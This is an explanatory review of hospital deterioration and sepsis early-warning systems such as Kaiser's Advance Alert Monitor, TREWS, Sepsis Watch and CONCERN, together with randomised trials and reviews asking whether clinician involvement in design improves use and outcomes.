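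When a patient's predicted risk is 8% or more, an alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. She reviews the patient's record and, if necessary, contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may start emergency treatment, ask for a palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse keeps following the patient to make sure staff complete the agreed steps. Rapid response nurses are on duty at all hours and have no patients of their own.

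Kaiser chose this arrangement after a pilot in two hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. It hid the scores from clinicians in the other 19 hospitals to prevent alert fatigue. The threshold also keeps the workload low, at one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about 3 per 100 patient-days. Gonem and colleagues' figure for NEWS2 was more than ten times higher. But at this threshold, the model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

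The 19 hospitals launched the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar and colleagues used this staggered launch to compare 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running. They calculated every patient's score afterwards in the same way, so a change in how staff saw the scores could not affect who counted as high risk.

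With the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% without it. After adjustment for illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar's team estimates that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year (interval 209 to 831). Patients also went home slightly sooner, and fewer of them needed intensive care. Because staff might have neglected patients who had not triggered an alert, the team also checked for harm to them and found no rise in deaths.

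A staggered launch gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because hospitals that have the programme can be compared with those still waiting for it. If deaths are falling everywhere for another reason, they will also fall at the waiting hospitals. But only the first three hospitals started in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 according to geography and the availability of the teams that set up the programme, so a hospital that was improving anyway could have started earlier.

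The way the team counted deaths also introduced a small bias. Patients whose 30 days ran past the end of the study counted as survivors unless they had already died. Every hospital had the programme by then, so this slightly favours the programme. The bias can't explain much of the result, because a separate survival analysis, which followed patients only for as long as the data lasted, gave almost the same answer.

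How the programme worked is unclear. Escobar's team found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. Patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that does not explain why fewer died. The records did not show exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when, so the team could not rule out that a general change in the hospitals' culture had lowered the number of deaths.

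### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) detects sepsis and alerts the people treating the patient. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained it on five years of records from three hospitals. It flags the patient in the electronic record without a pop-up, and the doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until there is more information. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, 73% of them within three hours. They say the published figure for most systems of this kind is between 6% and 45%.

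To find out why clinicians used the machine learning system, researchers interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood the machine learning, and some thought the system simply checked measurements against fixed cutoffs. This didn't seem to bother them. They had learned what to expect by watching how the system behaved with different patients, or they relied on a recommendation from a colleague or head of department. Some wanted to know whether the patients in the validation studies resembled their own.

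Clinicians also had access to the developers of TREWS, who went to staff meetings, explained their design choices and adjusted the display and the sensitivity of the alerts. One clinician wanted to know the motivation behind the tool because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". The hospital's previous sepsis alert was also easy to improve on. One doctor called it irritating because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

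Clinicians' most important request was for later alerts, because they wanted to check a warning against something they could see at the bedside. Developers usually try to give as much warning as possible, but the TREWS developers made the system wait until a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think this helped doctors to trust it. The wait must also have reduced the warning time, and the interviews can't show whether any patients suffered as a result. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

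Some interviewees worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, or that regulators would use TREWS to enforce treatment a doctor disagreed with. Everyone interviewed had used the system for at least six months and had agreed to take part, so people who disliked it may be missing from the sample. Johns Hopkins and two of the developers receive income from the company that licenses TREWS.

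The evidence that TREWS helps patients has a different weakness from that of the New Jersey and Kaiser studies. The researchers compared patients whose alerts a doctor confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts doctors dismissed or answered later. When doctors confirmed an alert promptly, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter and patients were less likely to die. All of the patients had an alert, so the comparison can't show how they would have done without the system.

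Doctors may respond more slowly in circumstances that are already dangerous. For example, if the hospital is riskier at night and doctors also respond more slowly then, slow responses would be associated with worse outcomes even if prompt responses had no effect.

| Shift | Patients with an alert | Answered promptly | Risk of death, however fast the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 1,000 | 800 | 10% |
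| Night | 1,000 | 500 | 16% |

Of the 1,300 patients with prompt answers, 160 (12.3%) die, compared with 100 (14.3%) of the other 700. A researcher who ignored the shift would conclude that prompt answers prevent deaths.

At the five hospitals, doctors responded faster to alerts that came during the day. They were more likely to dismiss an alert at night, or when a patient with sepsis lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. The researchers adjusted for such recorded differences, but the records did not show which doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, and might have ordered them just as fast without TREWS.

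A high response rate doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Doctors confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but only about half of those patients met the researchers' definition of sepsis. The definition may have been too narrow, or some patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

### A model that front-line staff proposed

Clinicians took part from the start in Sepsis Watch, a sepsis project at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. The hospital had already tried an automated version of NEWS that alerted ward nurses, but they largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor moves to intensive care fell. In October 2015 a group of front-line clinicians proposed the new project. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of work before its launch in the emergency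 department in November 2018.

Doctors, rapid response nurses, statisticians and data scientists designed the model and the workflow together. Clinicians chose the measurements and time limits that define sepsis. They prioritized positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and were willing to accept a model that was hard to explain if it improved that share, because treatment is much the same whatever has caused the sepsis. The model is a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour, and a simpler program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the definition.

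Because of the failure with NEWS, the team sent the new alerts to rapid response nurses. A nurse reviews the patients on a tablet or phone and calls the emergency doctor about everyone who has sepsis or is at high risk. Patients go on the treatment list only after the doctor agrees. The first version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but after repeated meetings with the nurses, the designers removed this option so that every patient stayed visible. The planned screen of risk scores became a tool for tracking each patient's care.

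Sepsis Watch's effect on patients is less well documented than its design. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped to build the tool, reports that the hospital has doubled the share of patients who get all the recommended sepsis care within three hours. MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, describes the formal evaluation as a study of 32,003 patients in a single group, with completion of that care as the main outcome. Without a control group, the study can't separate the model's effect from other influences. When the project began, American authorities were preparing to publish hospitals' scores on this measure, which gave every hospital a reason to improve. The tool also reminds staff which steps are still due, and these reminders could raise the share even if the predictions were poor.

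Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the Sepsis Watch model in the emergency departments of another hospital group, Summa Health. The study addresses the model's accuracy elsewhere, but a hospital that installs the model would still have to find nurses to answer the alerts.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a 2024 before-and-after study of a similar model in two other emergency departments, links the model's launch to a fall of 1.9 percentage points in deaths from sepsis and a rise of 5.0 points in completed care. Nurses reported telling a doctor their concern in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. As with TREWS, the nurses may have spoken up most readily about patients who were obviously ill.

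Duke has since built a second model, for deterioration of any kind on its step-down wards, which care for patients who need closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides. In an April 2026 update, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that the model went live in May 2025 and had sent 3,966 alerts about 1,437 stays at the main hospital. The nurses who receive the alerts asked for changes, so the software now waits six hours instead of four before sending another alert about the same patient, and it leaves out patients receiving comfort care. A study of the model's effect on patients is still to come.

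### Trends and comparison wards

In a simple before-and-after study, an existing trend can look like an effect of the model. If a hospital's death rate was 5%, 4.5%, 4% and 3.5% in four successive years, the average for the last two years is a full point below the average for the first two. A model launched in the middle would seem to have saved lives even if no clinician had used it. Hospitals also tend to launch models when they are worried about their results, so an unusually bad year may come just before the launch and a more typical one just after.

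Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the change on wards with the model to the change over the same period on wards without it, a method called difference-in-differences. If the death rate falls from 10% to 8% on wards with alerts and from 9% to 8% on the others, researchers attribute only the extra percentage point to the model. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes the method's use for CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert, with 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to specialist wards that had no alerts. The method assumes that both groups of wards would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is hard to check when they treat different illnesses.

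A New York study used wards without alerts more directly. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, researchers ran a model on four units with 2,740 patients but sent alerts to staff for only one group. Patients in that group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die within 30 days. The paper's title refers to alerts "to prevent escalation of care", so it is again unclear whether more escalation is a good or bad result. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and they stopped early because of the pandemic.

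Even with comparison wards, a study can't separate a model's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. New Jersey's hospitals introduced the index together with training and automatic calls to the rapid response team, and Kaiser's hospitals gained nurses who had no other patients. A rapid response team may reduce deaths even without a new model. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* reports a fall from 15.5 to 13.7 deaths per 1,000 discharges after one hospital introduced such a team. The estimated benefit was larger once the researchers adjusted for the earlier trend.

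The 2024 meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines results for many different sepsis alerts, and its estimate is close to those for the other systems.

| What hospitals introduced | Comparison | Effect on deaths (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NEWS | 11 studies pooled by Scott and colleagues | Odds ratio 0.79 (0.66 to 0.94) |
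| Sepsis alerts in emergency departments | 18 studies pooled | Relative risk 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | Before and after | Odds ratio 0.82 |
| Rapid response team | Before and after, adjusted for the earlier trend | Relative risk 0.83 (0.69 to 0.98) |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Staggered launch | Relative risk 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |

Deaths fell by roughly a fifth with a paper score, with a 31-item index and with a team that had no new model, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because some cover only high-risk patients and others a whole hospital. If the quality of the prediction were the main cause, the results would probably differ more. Deaths may have fallen in all three cases because someone with critical-care skills reached the patient sooner. The results may also share a bias, since hospitals that launch such programmes are usually trying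 to improve in other ways, and successful launches are more likely to be published.

### Engagement in the response

Clinicians had very different roles in the four systems with the best-documented workflows.

| System | Clinicians' part in the model | Clinicians' part in the workflow | Who gets the alert first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | None from the hospitals' own staff | Chose the score bands and who receives alerts | Rapid response team |
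| Advance Alert Monitor | Kaiser's physician-researchers helped to build it | Remote and rapid response nurses run it; ward staff had training | Remote nurse |
| TREWS | Asked for alerts to wait for organ dysfunction | Served as champions and asked for adjustments | The patient's own doctor or nurse |
| Sepsis Watch | Proposed it, defined sepsis and set priorities for accuracy | Designed it with the developers | Rapid response nurse |

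Duke's clinicians did the most to shape their model, but the evidence that deaths fell is better for Kaiser and New Jersey. New Jersey's staff had no part in the formula, so a promising result doesn't require front-line involvement in building the model. The staff there still made decisions that could easily matter more than the choice of variables. They adjusted the number of alerts and made sure the alerts went to people whose job is to respond, rather than to busy ward nurses.

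The study can't prove that those decisions made the difference, because none of the 11 hospitals ran the index without them. There is indirect support from another large American hospital system, where doctors and nurses made little use of the same index, and from Duke's two attempts. Nurses on Duke's wards ignored the NEWS alerts, and the hospital now sends its alerts to rapid response nurses. But Duke changed the model and the recipients at the same time, so comparing the two attempts can't show which change mattered.

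*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, gives more weight to clinicians' involvement in the design. It compares TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model and calls co-design with clinicians a major contributor to TREWS's better results. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. But the commentary also notes that the two systems differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. The interviews at Johns Hopkins fit a narrower version of the claim, since clinicians there valued being able to question the developers and change when alerts appeared, but cared little about the model's inner workings.

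The response to an alert also has to suit each hospital. Duke's three hospitals send deterioration alerts to differently organised nursing teams, and at one hospital the developers plan to set the thresholds according to how many patients the nurses can see. Kaiser can spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar's team acknowledges that many others could not afford to copy it. A small hospital with no rapid response nurse at night could buy the same model and have only the ward nurse to alert.

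## Randomised trials: scores that include nurses' judgement

Random assignment largely removes the main weakness of before-and-after studies, because wards without the score go through the same winter, staff shortages and safety campaigns. The trials also avoid intervention bias, because researchers count patient outcomes rather than correct warnings.

Two large trials have tested scores that include nurses' judgement. The American CONCERN trial used a model based on how nurses keep their records, and a Danish trial let nurses change a patient's NEWS total.

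### Randomising wards instead of patients

Drug trials usually randomise individual patients, but this works badly for a score that staff see on a ward. If a nurse looks after ten patients and sees a warning colour beside some of them, she will probably start looking at the others differently too. The two groups would then get similar care, and the trial would underestimate the score's effect. Clinicians also move around the hospital, which is why Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, chose a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole clinical units.

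Randomising anything smaller than a ward can cause other problems. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, describe the CoMET trial, in which only some beds had a display of the patient's risk. Clinicians tended to move the patients they thought were sicker into those beds, so the groups were no longer comparable.

Cluster trials need far more patients than trials that randomise patients individually. Patients on the same ward share staff, routines and often a type of illness, so each extra patient from that ward adds less information than one from another ward. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of patients per ward and the ICC (intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. CONCERN had 60,893 hospital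 stays on 74 units, or about 823 per unit. If the ICC were 0.01, the divisor would be 9.2, and the trial would provide about as much information as one that randomised 6,600 patients individually.

Chance can also leave the groups unequal when there are few clusters. Randomising 60,000 patients individually would almost guarantee similar groups, but randomising 74 units, or eight hospitals, does not.

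### What the CONCERN model uses

On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a reading in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records have nothing as visible, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses type beside their measurements. But nurses still behave differently when they are worried, and some of that behaviour shows up in the record.

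*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of nurses' judgement. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours on a unit where the policy is every six, or withhold a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. A pulse of 60 adds no points to a NEWS2 score. The CONCERN model uses extra measurements, withheld medicines, additional notes and entries at unusual times to predict deterioration in the next 24 hours. In earlier tests on stored records, it was about as accurate as MEWS but gave its warning 42 hours sooner.

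The result appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in, so it doesn't interrupt their work. The software updates the icon every hour, and a double click opens a screen with the reasons for the colour and the trend over the past three days. The hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help and added no escalation protocol or response team for CONCERN.

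### The trial and its results

The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States, starting in October 2020 at one and October 2021 at the other. Each system contributed a teaching hospital and a community hospital. Half of the 74 units showed the icon. The table gives the main results from *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), except the length-of-stay ratio, which the team has since corrected. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

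| Outcome | Units with the score (33,024 stays) | Units without it (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99) |

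The risk of death at any given moment in hospital was 35.6% lower on units with the score. Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not clearly differ. NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates that one more patient survived for every 250 on units with the score. Applying the adjusted hazard ratio to the death rate on the other units gives a figure closer to 300.

The original report also said stays were 11.2% shorter, but its own adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%. According to Yin and colleagues, a correction published in 2026 changed the ratio to 0.96, which makes stays about 4%, or roughly seven hours, shorter. The project's page at Columbia University, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, still lists 11.2%.

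A one-third fall in deaths is a remarkably large effect for CONCERN, which shows staff a coloured dot. Weaker studies reported falls of around a fifth in hospitals that hired nurses to answer alerts or sent the alerts straight to a rapid response team. CONCERN's true effect may be smaller than reported, for several reasons.

Randomisation put 12 intensive care units in the group without the score and only nine in the group with it. Patients in intensive care die and develop sepsis more often, so this imbalance would make the group without the score look worse. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care. The raw rate of sepsis was 22% lower with the score, but the adjusted risk was only 7.5% lower. The estimated reduction in deaths changed less, from 42% to 36%. Both adjusted estimates depend on the statistical model having captured the difference between the groups.

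The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order or were receiving comfort care before any of the outcomes occurred. Doctors write many of these orders during the hospital stay. If a yellow icon prompted a doctor to discuss a dying patient's wishes a day sooner, the researchers would have excluded that patient on a unit that used the score but counted the same patient on a unit that didn't.

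The table also includes only deaths that were the first serious event of the stay, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. This matters because the score increased transfers. The adjusted ratios correspond to about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers in the units with the score than they would have had without it. The extra transfers could account for the whole benefit only if almost all of those patients died in intensive care, which is unlikely. But some probably did, and the published ratio leaves out their deaths.

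### More transfers to intensive care

Rossetti and colleagues think unanticipated transfers rose by 24.9% because the score helped staff recognise deterioration sooner and move patients to intensive care while treatment could still change the outcome. Yin and colleagues accept that more transfers can be a good sign, and cite CONCERN as the reason not to treat every transfer as a failure. Rapid response calls are hard to interpret for the same reason, and were counted as a success in New Jersey but as a bad outcome at Stanford.

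The CONCERN team has since analysed 1,013 stays with an unanticipated transfer from an ordinary ward. Patients from units with the score were less likely to die and went home sooner, according to Columbia University. This fits the team's explanation, but it would also happen if the score led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill, because they would be less likely to die whether or not the transfer helped them. A second analysis, of only 54 patients who later developed sepsis, found that those transferred soon after their score rose were more likely to survive.

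### How nurses took part in the design

All the nurses on the units supplied data to CONCERN just by doing their jobs, without anyone asking for their opinions. A much smaller number helped to design the tool, and only these nurses took part in clinician engagement in the usual sense.

The three researchers who have led most of the work, Sarah Rossetti, Patricia Dykes and Kenrick Cato, are all nurses. Their team chose the model's inputs from earlier research on nurses' records and from expert opinion. They then held design sessions, focus groups and simulations with nurses and doctors, and changed the design after each stage. Clinicians said they did not want alarms that interrupt them, so the developers used icons. They also limited red icons to about 2% or 3% of patients, which means at most one patient on a typical day on a 30-bed ward.

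Clinicians in the focus groups wanted to understand how the model reached its results. The protocol cites this, and the limits of one hospital group's computers, as reasons for choosing logistic regression. The trial report, however, describes gradient-boosted decision trees, which are harder to follow. It also says that the screen behind the icon lists the factors that produced each score, so clinicians' wishes may have influenced the display more than the choice of model.

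Before the launch, 17 nurses tried the tool in six simulation sessions. Each unit with the score had champions who trained their colleagues, and staff got posters, pocket cards and half an hour of teaching. The other units got none of this. The trial tested the icon together with the training and the champions, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' part in the design.

### If nurses change how they record

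A model based on nurses' habits could stop working if those habits change, and nurses may well change them once they know the software counts their measurements. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might take an extra set of measurements to turn the icon yellow. This is a useful signal if she is right to be worried, much like adding points to a score by hand. But if many nurses do it routinely, doctors will learn very little from a yellow icon.

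The model's output could also reinforce itself. Suppose a patient's icon turns yellow and the nurse, seeing it, starts to check him every two hours. The more frequent checks then keep the icon yellow, even though he is no worse. Unrelated changes could also weaken the score. If a manager orders two-hourly checks for everyone, frequent checks no longer indicate a nurse's concern. On a badly understaffed night, nurses may not have time for the extra checks that would have identified the sickest patient, so his icon stays green. According to the protocol, staff might overlook a green patient.

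The team originally planned to release a new version of the model every three months, partly because they foresaw that nurses might change what they recorded in response to it. Rossetti explains that, on the advice of their advisory board, they instead checked the model's performance at the first health system before starting at the second, found no need for an update, and used one version throughout. The trial measured deaths under real conditions, so its result already includes the effect of any change in recording during the trial year. It is still uncertain how the model performs after several years, when nurses know exactly what turns an icon yellow.

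A later study found that the same approach could predict deterioration in records from 208 American hospitals. This suggests that it can work across different hospitals, but the nurses who made those records did not know their entries would be scored.

### Letting nurses change the score

The Danish trial gave nurses' judgement a more explicit role. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* explains that people call NEWS a "one-size-fits-all" system because hospitals use the same points for every adult. Nurses using the Individual Early Warning Score start with the NEWS total and can raise or lower it after assessing the patient.

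Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, compared the adjustable score with ordinary NEWS in eight hospitals from October 2018 to September 2019. Half of the hospitals, chosen at random, started with the adjustable score and half with NEWS, and then they swapped. This crossover design compares each hospital with itself, so a hospital that always has sicker patients affects both sides equally. The trial included 90,964 patients who stayed longer than 24 hours.

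The researchers hoped that nurses could safely take fewer routine measurements. They needed to show only that the adjustable score did not lead to many extra deaths, rather than that it saved lives, so they used a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be, and it passes if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. Here the margin was 0.5 percentage points, or five extra deaths within 30 days per 1,000 patients.

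| | Adjustable score | NEWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 46,470 | 44,494 |
| Died within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Scores recorded per patient per day | 3.10 | 3.14 |

The estimated difference was 2.2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more. The upper end was just below the limit of five, so the adjustable score passed.

The result is less reassuring than the word "non-inferior" suggests. Five extra deaths per 1,000 would increase the NEWS death rate by more than a tenth, and a hospital might reasonably accept that risk only in exchange for a large reduction in work. But the number of scores fell only from 3.14 to 3.10 per patient per day. That is one fewer set of measurements for every 25 days of patient care, or about one fewer a day on a full 30-bed ward where nurses take 94.

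An adjustable score can also pass a non-inferiority trial because nurses rarely adjust it. If they leave nearly every total unchanged, the two groups get nearly the same care and have similar death rates, so the trial barely tests the adjustments. Langkjaer and colleagues saw wards where nobody changed a score. The trial is better evidence that hospitals can safely permit adjustments than that frequent adjustments are safe.

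Two subgroups had more deaths with the adjustable score: patients in hospitals that used it in autumn and winter, and surgical patients. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the first result to the season and advise caution when using the score for surgical patients. They have no proven explanation for the surgical result, and subgroup results are often due to chance. But a nurse who takes points off after an operation may be dismissing the first sign of bleeding or infection as a normal effect of surgery.

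The two trials used nurses' judgement at different moments. In the Danish trial, a nurse had to decide that the total score was wrong, change it under her own name and accept the blame if she was mistaken. CONCERN detected a nurse's unease from an extra blood pressure reading, possibly before she was willing to tell a doctor that anything was wrong. This difference could help explain why one trial found a large effect and the other almost none, but the trials also differed in their patients, comparisons and research questions.

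### Other trials of scores and alerts

Most other randomised trials have found little or no benefit, even with accurate models. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one, so the model clearly identified patients at higher risk. But among patients with alerts, telling a nurse about the risk made no difference to how many died or went to intensive care.

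One response was to send the alerts to someone with more power to act. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested this in 2014 on eight medical units of an American hospital. The rapid response team received alerts about some patients, while alerts about others were hidden. Transfers to intensive care were almost identical in the two groups. *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards* describes a 2010 Cape Town trial of a MEWS chart in which the main outcome was nurses' responses. Only 50 of the 122 full-time nurses took part, and the hospital withdrew the chart afterwards.

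The main exception is SCREEN, which Critical Care Reviews describes as a stepped-wedge trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards. In this design, wards start using the tool one after another, as Kaiser's hospitals did, but the order is fully randomised.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cape Town, 2010 | MEWS chart and training on three surgical wards, ordinary charts on three | No statistically significant difference in how nurses responded to deterioration |
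| Alerts to a nurse, 2013 | Nurse told of the alert, or not | No difference in deaths or transfers to intensive care |
| Alerts to the rapid response team, 2014 | Alerts sent or hidden, 571 patients | 17.8% moved to intensive care, against 18.2% |
| SCREEN, 2025 | Wards before and after starting sepsis screening, in random order | Fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days |
| CoMET, 2026 | Risk display on or off, by bed | Hard to interpret, because clinicians moved sicker patients to beds with the display |
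| RISKINDEX, 2026 | Emergency clinicians shown a machine-learning score, or not | The score changed the treatment plan for 1 of 644 patients |

Yin and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of surveillance tools outside intensive care and found 28. They pooled six of them, with 13,716 observations, to estimate the effect on deaths. Compared with usual care, the odds ratio was 0.91 for alerts based on fixed rules (95% credible interval 0.35 to 2.30) and 1.22 for alerts from predictive models (0.61 to 2.31). The interval for predictive models runs from a 39% reduction in the odds of death to more than a doubling. Adding SCREEN brought the estimate for fixed rules to 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41), which is still uncertain. These figures exclude CONCERN, which included intensive care units and reported a type of ratio that the reviewers did not combine with the others.

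Most of these trials were too small to detect a fall in deaths of a fifth, the size that before-and-after studies tend to report, so they don't prove that alerts are useless. But the evidence for such a fall comes mainly from studies without random assignment. The evidence for NEWS also comes mainly from such studies. Scott and colleagues pooled seven studies of its effect on admissions to intensive care. Only one was randomised, and the combined estimate was uncertain (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.09). None of the five studies in *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries*, a review from June 2026, found a significant difference in deaths.

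The trials also weaken the idea that a good response team is enough. Yin and colleagues pooled three randomised trials of rapid response or critical care outreach services and found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14). The single-hospital study that linked a new response team to a 17% fall in deaths was not randomised.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes the plan for a stepped-wedge trial in several South Korean hospitals. The results are still to come. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company in Seoul.

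### No trial of engagement itself

All of these trials compare a tool with no tool, or one tool with another. No published trial appears to have randomised clinician engagement. CONCERN comes closest in spirit, but the same design sessions preceded both halves of the trial, and the units without the score had no tool. The Danish trial randomised whether nurses could change a score that other people had designed.

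The trial that comes closest to testing clinician engagement did not involve a risk score. *Transforming nursing assessment in acute hospitals* (Douglas, 2024) describes ENCORE, a cluster-randomised trial that grew out of a partnership between clinicians and academics who were worried about how nurses on general wards examined patients. Facilitators worked with each ward's staff to introduce a fuller routine examination, aiming to reduce emergency calls and serious harm. Because ENCORE compared wards with and without the programme, it can't separate the effect of involving the nurses from the effect of the examination they learned.

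In a direct test, every hospital would receive the same model. Half the hospitals, chosen at random, would install it as supplied. In the other half, ward staff would first help set the threshold, choose who receives the alerts and write the response protocol. Researchers would then count how often staff acted on the alerts and how many patients died. The trial would have to randomise hospitals rather than wards, because nurses on one ward would soon hear what the next ward had decided, and it would need many hospitals. A large hospital group already planning to install a model could run the trial by varying only how each hospital prepares.

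## Comparisons across systems: whether engagement predicts use

Even without a trial that randomises engagement, researchers can compare many existing systems and check whether those built with their users did better. The largest collections of such systems are in reviews of clinical decision support, which covers any tool that turns a patient's data into advice for a clinician. These tools include risk scores, but many of the trials in the reviews test simpler ones, such as reminders to give a vaccine or warnings about a drug interaction.

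### Reviews of which features go with success

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 studies from randomised trials published up to 2003. It checked each system for 15 features that experts had recommended, including whether local users helped develop it. Systems significantly improved practice in 68% of trials. Four features independently predicted success: the advice appeared automatically, it came at the time and place of the decision, it recommended an action, and a computer produced it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 significantly improved practice.

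User involvement was not one of the four features. Kawamoto and colleagues also reviewed direct comparisons between versions of a system, and reported that effectiveness stayed about the same when developers recruited local clinicians. This evidence is over 20 years old and doesn't come from deterioration scores, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of engagement in these reviews.

Eight years later, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) repeated the exercise with 162 trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*. They used meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and estimates how the odds of success vary with a system's features. They counted a system as successful if it significantly improved care or patients' health on the trial's main outcome, or on at least half of the outcomes if there was no single main one. By this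 standard, 58% succeeded.

Developers had consulted local users in 19% of the successful trials and 18% of the unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 2.48). This is weak evidence against a benefit from engagement, because only about 30 of the trials reported any consultation. About 58% of the systems developed without consultation succeeded, so the interval is compatible with a success rate from 40% to 77% for those developed with it.

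The two reviews also disagree about other features. Roshanov and colleagues suspect that the earlier review tested too many features on too few trials. It had only 23 unsuccessful comparisons for 15 features, and by their rule of ten unsuccessful comparisons per feature, it would have needed about 460 trials.

Both reviews mainly compare different systems in different hospitals. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) instead uses 66 controlled studies that compared decision support with and without a particular factor. The table compares its results for adherence to recommended care with those of the older reviews.

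| Feature | Kawamoto and colleagues, 2005 | Roshanov and colleagues, 2013 (odds ratio for success) | Van de Velde and colleagues, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local users involved | Effectiveness largely unchanged | 1.11 (0.49 to 2.48) | Not among the main findings |
| Advice appears automatically | 75% succeeded, against none on demand | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.54) | Large improvement |
| Advice inside the record or ordering system | Success rate 37 points higher | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.80), adjusted | – |
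| Clinician must give a reason for overriding | Success rate 41 points higher | 11.23 (1.98 to 63.72), adjusted | Little or no difference |
| Developers ran the trial | – | 4.35 (1.66 to 11.44), adjusted | – |

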